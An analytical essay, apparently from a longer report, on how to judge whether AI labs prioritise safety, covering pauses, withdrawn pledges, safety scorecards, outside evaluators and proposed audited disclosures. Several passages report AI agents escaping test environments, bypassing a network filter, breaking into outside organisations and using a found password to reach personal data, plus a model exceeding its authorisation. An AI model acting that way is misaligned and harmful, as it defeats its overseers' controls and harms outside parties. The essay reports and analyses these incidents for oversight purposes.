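Before July, a lab that paused training had to explain to investors why it was falling behind. Afterwards, a lab that carried on had to explain that too. Restraint after the break-in is therefore weaker evidence of commitment, as an invented example shows. Suppose that before the incident a committed lab had a 30 percent chance of pausing some training in a given period, and an uncommitted one 5 percent. After the incident the chances rise to 90 and 60 percent. An observer who starts at even odds would then reach these conclusions:

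| Period | Likelihood ratio of a pause | Probability of "committed" after a pause | Probability of "committed" after no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 | 86% | 42% |
| After the incident | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 | 60% | 20% |

A pause before the incident raises the observer's confidence that the lab prioritizes safety from 50 to 86 percent, while the same pause afterwards raises it only to 60. Carrying on as usual, by contrast, is much stronger evidence against a lab after a serious incident than before one.

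### What labs paused afterwards

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This training prepares models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during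 the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI paused in response to its own agents' misbehaviour.

Both pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but they are weak evidence of commitment to safety. The company decided when each would end, and a lab that only wanted profit would also stop a training process that kept producing break-ins, to avoid lawsuits and angry customers.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI couldn't reverse this decision unnoticed, since customers would see the release. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had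 a commercial reason to withhold it. A month later Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was expecting a successor called 6.2 Astra. If that model appears soon, OpenAI will have lost one release but may not have fallen behind its competitors.

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Its prospectus later described four models that escaped their test environments in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to take control of an outside system and accessed someone's personal data.

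Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The pause is stronger evidence that the company prioritizes safety, because training environments make models more capable and pausing them slows a lab's main work. Suspending the tests was a sensible precaution but only a small sacrifice, since it interrupted safety work and lost little revenue.

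Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins is better evidence than the pauses. The company found them by searching its own records and disclosed them nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, but according to KTVU, Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Too little is public to judge what Meta's delay of a Muse model shows about its safety priorities. Meta's Muse AI broke into another company during a cybersecurity test, in an incident that KTVU dates to 5 August, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry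 as a whole didn't need to slow down, so the delay supported his argument against outside limits. Unless Meta says how long it waited and what it fixed, outsiders can't tell the delay from an ordinary late product.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next training run on 30 November, but the company had made the decision more than a month earlier. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October said the company had "recently" chosen to put off training a new base model "for more than a month". According to NDTV, the reasons in the prospectus included protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay added improving alignment. A lab that only wanted profit would also protect its weights, so the alignment work is better evidence of a commitment to safety.

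Ortutay reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks bring about as much improvement as twelve weeks did the year before. But Anthropic delayed only pre-training. It continued smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It was also holding back some newer models from general release until its safeguards against misuse improved.

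Outsiders can't check the delay itself. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders will learn when training begins only if the evaluators working inside the company report it. Anthropic may also have had an ordinary reason to wait. It expected the last of the chips it is renting from SpaceXAI to arrive in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Those chips may have had nothing to do with the delayed run, but if Anthropic was short of computing power, it might have started in January anyway.

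The timing of the delay falls in between. Amodei said no incident at Anthropic had prompted it, but in his September essay he wrote that two things had convinced him the industry must slow down: the Hugging Face break-in and how quickly AI had begun to speed up its own development.

### What the stock listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, between the prospectus and the essay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for the listing. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that warnings about catastrophe had helped Anthropic commercially for years by setting it apart from its rivals. If so, a company with shares to sell might exaggerate its caution.

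The shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so investors had already had time to react. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day because the index company MSCI was adding it at the close. The essay contained other news as well. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped it write faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

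The listing also gives reasons to believe the delay was real. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It gave this warning while preparing the largest share sale on record, and after a quarter in which, according to Mowshowitz, it had struggled against OpenAI.

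Shareholders may now press Anthropic to avoid delays, although its founders are well protected from them. According to Mowshowitz, the founders control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily afford a six-week delay, which makes the sacrifice less impressive. Anthropic will also find it harder to argue that money or investors prevented a longer delay.

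### Asking for 90 days and waiting 14

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law on the most advanced models. Labs would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they first use it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs. Officials could block models whose safeguards didn't match their abilities. Labs would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

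The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. It would give researchers time to study a new model before the next one depends on it. Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next. A long wait would therefore slow the company considerably.

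Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. A lab with a three-month lead would lose about 16 percent of it (14 of 90 days) to a wait of this length, and between two thirds and all of it to the proposed legal wait.

Häggström (2026) does a similar calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude bring AI to the point where nobody can stop it, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumption, the legal wait would delay it by between 360 and 540 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

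The difference between the two numbers doesn't by itself show bad faith. A law would slow every leading lab, so none would lose its place, while a lab that waited 90 days alone might hand the lead to a rival. In the race model, giving up the lead helps only if the rival is at least as careful. But the difference also fits a less generous explanation, that a rich company may want rules that smaller rivals can barely afford. Tech Trenches suspects that mandatory testing and waiting would be that expensive for them.

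The 14 days do poorly on the four tests. They cost little and came after months of public alarm. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about who would check that the company observes the wait. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Still, Anthropic now does more on its own than it offered to earlier in the year. In June it said a pause would need the other leading labs to take part, according to Scientific American. In September the only step it took alone was to admit outside evaluators, which Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) described as letting others watch rather than braking. By the end of November it had delayed a training run and accepted a short wait without requiring anything of its rivals.

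OpenAI published its own appeal on the same day as Amodei's essay, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking every leading lab to promise the same. Tech Trenches notes that the post included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Until OpenAI says what would make it stop, it gives up nothing by making the promise.

### Promises that labs withdrew

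Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Under version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The July version says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in some cases where the policy doesn't require it.

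Anthropic's other stated reason, besides the competition Kaplan cited, was that no single company could contain the most serious risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, defends the change. The policy had always allowed revisions, and it had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

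Both can be right. The pledge was weaker than it looked, and Anthropic dropped it in a close race, when it would have mattered most. A lab that only wanted profit would have done the same, but so might a lab committed to safety that believed stopping alone would achieve nothing, so the change counts only moderately against Anthropic. The November delay later showed that the company would sometimes hold back when no rule required it.

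Anthropic made this change openly and published its reasons, but an earlier change was easier to miss. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The main version history left out the removal of the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page included it.

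The company revised its policy twice more in April 2026, then again in May and July. Readers have to keep comparing versions to know what it currently promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* makes this easier for one set of goals by archiving the old wording and explaining what happened. For example, its entry on automated tests of safeguards records that Anthropic finished the work in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target.

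OpenAI's change to its mission statement was less visible because it appeared in a tax filing. In an earlier filing, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the newer one, it is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI gave no reason in the filing. The new sentence is close to one in its 2018 charter, so the company may have been making its documents consistent. The removal of "safely" is weak evidence, since the word had never obliged OpenAI to do anything specific. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because it matches a change in how OpenAI is organised.

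### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill, and the full 37-page draft became public three days later. It would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and outside evaluation. Critics said those rules included parts of SB 53.

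Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk with similar numbers, but uses them mainly to decide what companies must report. Officials would have little room for precaution under the draft, because a court could act only when a risk of that size was imminent. By contrast, Amodei had called in June for giving the government the power to block releases, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

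The draft also contained provisions that critics liked. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He wrote in *AI #191* that Anthropic's first explanations made the situation seem worse. Within days, an Anthropic policy employee said the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei then wrote in his November essay that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

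Of the three retreats, this one counts most against the lab. Anthropic privately asked lawmakers for something that conflicted with its public position, and it changed course only after a leak, though the new position may be sincere. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic also lobbied against other regulation and mostly didn't support SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill. OpenAI objected to that bill too, and two of its former employees doubted its good faith. The leaked draft is better evidence than either accusation because anyone can read it.

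### How the decisions compare

The table applies the four tests to each decision. "Before" and "after" refer to the Hugging Face break-in unless the entry names another kind of pressure.

| Decision | Cost to the lab | Could the lab undo or hide it? | Timing | Would a profit-seeking lab do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos | About two months of general sales and part of its lead | No | Before | Perhaps, for a shorter time |
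| OpenAI pauses training | Some weeks of training | Yes | After | Probably |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A major release | Not easily | After | Possibly |
| Anthropic pauses tests and training environments | Some training time | Yes | After | Probably |
| Meta delays Muse | Unknown | Yes | After | Unknown |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | At least six weeks | Yes, unless evaluators report it | After | For security, yes; for alignment, less likely |
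| Anthropic waits 14 days | Up to two weeks per model | Yes | After | Possibly |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Some trust, but it avoids a possible halt | No, it announced the change | Before, under pressure from competitors | Yes |
| OpenAI removes "safely" | Almost nothing | It was easy to miss | During its restructuring | Yes |
| Anthropic circulates its draft bill | Embarrassment after the leak | It was private until the leak | Before public criticism | Yes |

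Among the acts of restraint, only the limited release of Mythos does well on all four tests. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and the delayed training run come next because both were expensive, but the Astra decision followed a series of incidents and the training delay is hard to verify. The other pauses show that labs respond to accidents, as most companies would.

### Calvin and Amodei on the same record

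In October 2026 Nathan Calvin and Amodei argued in public about how to interpret Anthropic's conduct. Calvin listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with the company's call to slow down. Mowshowitz reprints the list and Amodei's full reply, and adds his own verdict.

Four of Calvin's items concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, about $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy use of compute to accelerate AI research, and Claude's growing role in that research. Two concern promises: version 3.0 of the scaling policy and a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Calvin says the weaker framework contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The last three are the remark about safety from "second place", the draft bill, and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic described Claude's break-ins as the result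 of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", an explanation it later retreated from.

Amodei called the first four ordinary business that predated his appeal for a slowdown. He defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He answered with his own list, which he said far outweighed Calvin's. It included the Mythos delay, support for SB 53 and for controls on chip exports to China, strict biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and a dispute with the Pentagon in February.

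Both lists include items related to California's SB 53. Amodei cites Anthropic's support for it in 2025, when that was politically risky. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering. Calvin cites the draft bill that would have overridden parts of the same law. An observer who knew only one of these would get the wrong idea of Anthropic's policy. The later act counts for more when judging the company now, but its reversal after the leak makes even that uncertain.

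Calvin and Amodei also judge Anthropic by different standards. Calvin asks whether its conduct fits its own call to slow down, and its huge purchases of computing power plainly fit badly with that call. Amodei asks whether it gives up more than a company in its position has to. A lab can make expensive sacrifices and still speed up AI development, so Amodei's list doesn't refute Calvin's. Mowshowitz agrees that many of Amodei's items came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to act as it did.

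Several of Amodei's items fail at least one test. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a profit-seeking lab might support them, although Amodei says they have caused trouble with partners the company depends on. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers loses revenue but may also make Claude harder for rivals to copy. The biological safeguards are better evidence because they block legitimate scientists while competitors advertise looser rules. Anthropic could relax these safeguards without an announcement, but biologists who use Claude every day would probably notice.

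The Pentagon dispute is the best example. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its government contract, worth up to $200 million. Officials also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could have devastated its business, according to *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic publicly refused despite this pressure. The refusal won it admirers, some of whom chalked messages of support outside its headquarters, but a lab that only wanted profit would probably have accepted the terms. Google later signed an agreement with the Pentagon that gave Google no veto over lawful uses. The dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up business to limit how customers use its models, but weaker evidence that it would give up its place in the race to build them.

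## Scorecards, disclosures and outside inspectors

Calvin and Amodei each chose which of Anthropic's decisions to list, so neither list is a fair sample of the company's conduct. A scorecard uses the same questions for every company, which makes awkward answers harder to leave out. Two large scorecards cover the leading labs, but both rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

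In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and research risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each.

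A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the researchers found no documents or the ones they found were insufficient. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Meta scored 66.7 percent. Apple came last with four points (13.3 percent).

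Wang and colleagues used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis, because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores through what they chose to publish. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, so a company could keep the other seven without publicizing it and still score badly on them.

This matters most for the protection of model weights, where a detailed account could help a thief. Most of the companies scored zero in this category. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the results table.

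OpenAI's first place shows how much company documents can leave out. The evidence covers 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and, by Kokotajlo's count, lost nearly half its AGI safety staff, but neither event could lower its score. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something that worked against them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

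One indicator comes close to measuring staffing. It covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, which handles harmful uses of its products. To pass, a company had to name the team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. OpenAI and Anthropic failed, and the only companies to pass were Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer that scored 36.7 percent overall.

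Another indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, and Apple earned the same point as Anthropic. Because the score is yes or no, a company with ten safety researchers can earn the same point as one with five hundred.

Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images only because its models produced neither, so those points don't measure how careful the company is. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 76.9 percent, which is only slightly lower than its actual score.

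### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses more kinds of evidence and relies more on judgement. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected company documents, test results, research and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

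Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
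| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

The industry as a whole was weakest in "existential safety," which is how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

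The letter grades can exaggerate small differences because the institute seems to round down. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and its drop to a C may reflect almost no change.

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of the seven is Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, the group that employs Calvin. Anthropic still came first, so there is no obvious sign that her place on the panel hurt the company. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how far the reviewers disagreed.

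This edition's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the pauses that followed it and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. In early December, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed this edition among its recent projects and did not list a later one.

### Do the grades measure safety or openness?

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade. The answers gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the other four companies, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

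Five of the ten indicators for information sharing, one of the six areas, record whether a company signed, endorsed, reported to or answered something. One of the five is support for a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute also concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", which is in tension with giving companies credit for joining voluntary ones.

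Leaving out that area hardly changes the result, though. If each letter grade counts at its listed value, Anthropic's average falls from 2.55 to 2.40, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.98, Google DeepMind's from 1.95 to 1.80 and Meta's from 1.05 to 1.00. The first figure in each pair is below the published score because of the rounding. The order of the four stays the same.

The larger problem is that reviewers also depended on disclosure in the other five areas. For instance, the institute reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI may well have no such team, but it also didn't answer the survey, and a company that had a good safety team but published nothing about it could get the same verdict.

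The institute accepts much of this criticism. It says companies control what they disclose, it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume official reports are true. It chose indicators for which public evidence showed real differences between companies, and left out important matters such as spending on the security of model weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between the leaders and the rest in the previous edition partly to limited disclosure.

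The institute also defends the index as a way to put pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, its chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now took part after showing little interest at first. Rewarding openness makes sense if the aim is to make labs more open, but it is harder to defend if the grades are meant to measure safety, because a lab can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

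Mistral, which came last, objects that the method penalises open models, which users can download and add their own controls to. That is a fair point about indicators such as whether safeguards are protected against later changes by users, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey. Tegmark says in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the institute contacted the company "many, many times".

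An overall grade can also hide a serious complaint. A reader who cares mainly about military use would learn little from Anthropic's overall C+. Reviewers gave the company the best grade for current harms, an area that includes military use, but criticised its "questionable military engagements". *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's first place with a reported link between its technology and an attack on an Iranian girls' school that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a person made the final decision.

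The most revealing part of the survey for judging labs by staffing is the institute's question about how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of them said how many people worked there. The form defined whom to count, so the lack of a definition can't explain why they left out the numbers.

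Another question was how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta "substantially", and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. Google DeepMind may have done more, or OpenAI may have judged itself by a stricter standard, so an outsider who takes the answers at face value risks marking a lab down for being candid.

Scorecards built on public documents also get worse when companies publish less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the large models behind many AI products became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before.

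### What outside testers can see and publish

Labs already let some outsiders test models before release, and the survey describes the terms. OpenAI said it had given testers a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests, and had given those who needed it access to the model's visible reasoning. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Two labs said the longest continuous access they had given a tester was more than two weeks.

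The labs have more control over what testers publish. At OpenAI, the results of tests done before a release are confidential, and testers need approval to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its own reports. METR still published its own account of one such test, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. Readers can't see what a company removed, so a statement like this from the tester is useful.

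Google DeepMind pays outside testers and says the payment never depends on what they find. It publishes its own summaries and has the final say over them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that the company's experts rated how harmful the results were and wrote the reports.

These tests also sometimes come too late. OpenAI told the institute that many of OpenAI's teams were using the model before outside testing finished. Testing this late can protect customers, but it can't guard against a model that misbehaves inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

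Even a perfect test of a model would show little about the lab's priorities. A tester can find that a model helps with cyberattacks without learning whether the safety team asked for another month to fix the problem.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a lab could learn about such requests. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Zarkesh was crediting Anthropic with letting evaluators in.

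Unlike outsiders, embedded evaluators could confirm when Anthropic's delayed training run begins, whether the company observes its 14-day wait, and how it arrived at its figures of 6 and 12 percent for safety compute. They could also see work that a company never mentions. METR reviews Anthropic's own risk reports, including one in October 2026, and can find weak arguments in them, but someone working in the building has a better chance of noticing what the reports leave out.

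How much the public gains from outside evaluators depends on the terms they work under. If a lab can choose the evaluators, end their contract and block what they write, it can suppress bad news. The evaluators' silence would then be hard to interpret, like that of OpenAI's former staff under the old exit terms. Evaluators also need written permission to speak to regulators and other outside experts. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill may be cautious for the same reason.

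A lab also has legitimate secrets, so it can't let evaluators publish everything they see. One compromise would be for the evaluators to publicly answer a short list of pre-agreed questions on fixed dates: whether the lab followed its framework, whether it kept to the delay it announced, and whether it refused them any records. The lab could remove trade secrets from the longer report, and the evaluators could say whether the removals changed their conclusions, as METR did with OpenAI.

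How inspectors are paid also matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it wasn't. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to random checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

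Chimney smoke is much easier to measure than a lab's commitment to safety, so the result may not fully apply to AI labs. But it is good evidence against letting labs choose and pay their inspectors. Evaluators who work inside a lab may also grow friendly with its staff or hope for a job there. Rotating them between labs would reduce both risks, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the lab works.

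### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

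The public can read the frameworks and release reports. The incident reports and internal summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so officials see them but outside observers do not. But the state's AI safety law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes published claims about that risk somewhat more credible.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess the large developers and publish annual reports.

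Neither law requires a lab to disclose how many people work on safety or how much compute they use. SB 53 uses compute only to decide which models it covers, with a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training. A lab can comply with both laws without publishing any of the figures that outsiders have tried to estimate.

Illinois' SB 315 will add audits from 2028. Auditors can give outsiders more reason to trust a lab's account of itself, but their findings depend on what they have to check. If they compare a lab's conduct with its own framework, they will examine staffing only where the lab has made a promise about it in that framework. A lab could fail such an audit for not giving its safety team a fixed share of compute it had promised, but it would pass if it had promised nothing specific.

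Whistleblower protection helps with matters that no form asks about, although SB 53 protects only some employees.

### A minimum disclosure

Five figures would let outsiders judge a lab's commitment to safety far better than they can now. Each needs a fixed definition and an auditor with access to the records behind it.

| Figure | Definition | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of compute | Share of research compute and of all compute over a full quarter, adjusted for the speed of the chips | Usage logs and a sample of projects |
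| Safety share of technical staff | People who spend more than half their time reducing harm from models | Payroll and interviews with a random sample |
| Requests refused | Compute and staff that safety teams asked for, and how much they got | Written requests and the replies |
| Releases delayed | Planned date, actual date and the safety problem that caused the delay | Plans that the lab gave the auditor beforehand |
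| Attrition by team | Share of each team on 1 January that had left by 31 December, for safety and capability teams | Personnel records |

Lifland's proposal for audited compute disclosures would supply the first of these figures, but not the other four.

The record of refused requests has to show the amounts requested as well as the number of requests. Suppose a safety team makes 20 requests for compute in a year. The lab grants 18 small ones, for one unit each, and refuses two large ones, for 41 units each. The lab can truthfully say it approved 90 percent of them, but the team got only 18 of the 100 units it asked for.

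The auditor needs release plans in advance because a lab can invent a delay afterwards by claiming that it had meant to release a model sooner. Outsiders couldn't check the original schedule for Anthropic's delayed training run. Releases are also delayed for ordinary reasons, so the lab should have to name the safety problem and say what it changed before the release.

An auditor should measure attrition by tracking everyone who was on the safety team at the start of the year. Otherwise a lab could hide resignations by dissolving the team. If 10 of a team's 30 members resign and the lab then moves the other 20 elsewhere, figures that cover only the teams still in place in December will omit the 10 resignations. Tracking the original 30 would show that a third left and how many of the others still work on safety. Attrition figures for the lab's capability teams would show whether the losses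 were unusual.

Labs could reasonably object that rivals would learn from exact compute totals, and that colleagues might recognise individuals in the figures for a small team. Percentages published a few months late would reveal much less, and a lab could combine teams of fewer than about 20 people. Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic has already calculated the share of its research compute that went to safety for one week, and as a listed company it has to produce audited accounts anyway.

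The figures would make it much harder for a lab to call safety a top priority while refusing most of what its safety teams ask for, though they would not show whether the safety work was any good.

### When a figure becomes a target

Once a published figure affects a lab's reputation or legal position, the lab has a reason to improve the figure in the easiest way available. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control.

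The cheapest way to meet a safety staffing quota is often to relabel existing employees. Suppose a law requires safety staff to be 10 percent of technical staff, and a lab has 100 among 2,000, or 5 percent. It could transfer 100 product engineers to safety work, or it could transfer only ten and give another 90 safety titles without changing their work. The lab would report 10 percent in either case, but in the second, only 110 of the 2,000, or 5.5 percent, would work on safety.

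Labs can also relabel compute as safety spending when a project serves both safety and capability. A manager who believes that reliability is part of safety can honestly report a lot of reliability work as safety work.

Several checks make relabelling harder. Someone other than the lab should define safety research, and work that serves both safety and capabilities should count as capability research unless the lab can show otherwise. Labs could report mixed projects in a second figure. If the definition changes, the lab should recalculate earlier years under the new one, so that a change in wording doesn't look like growth.

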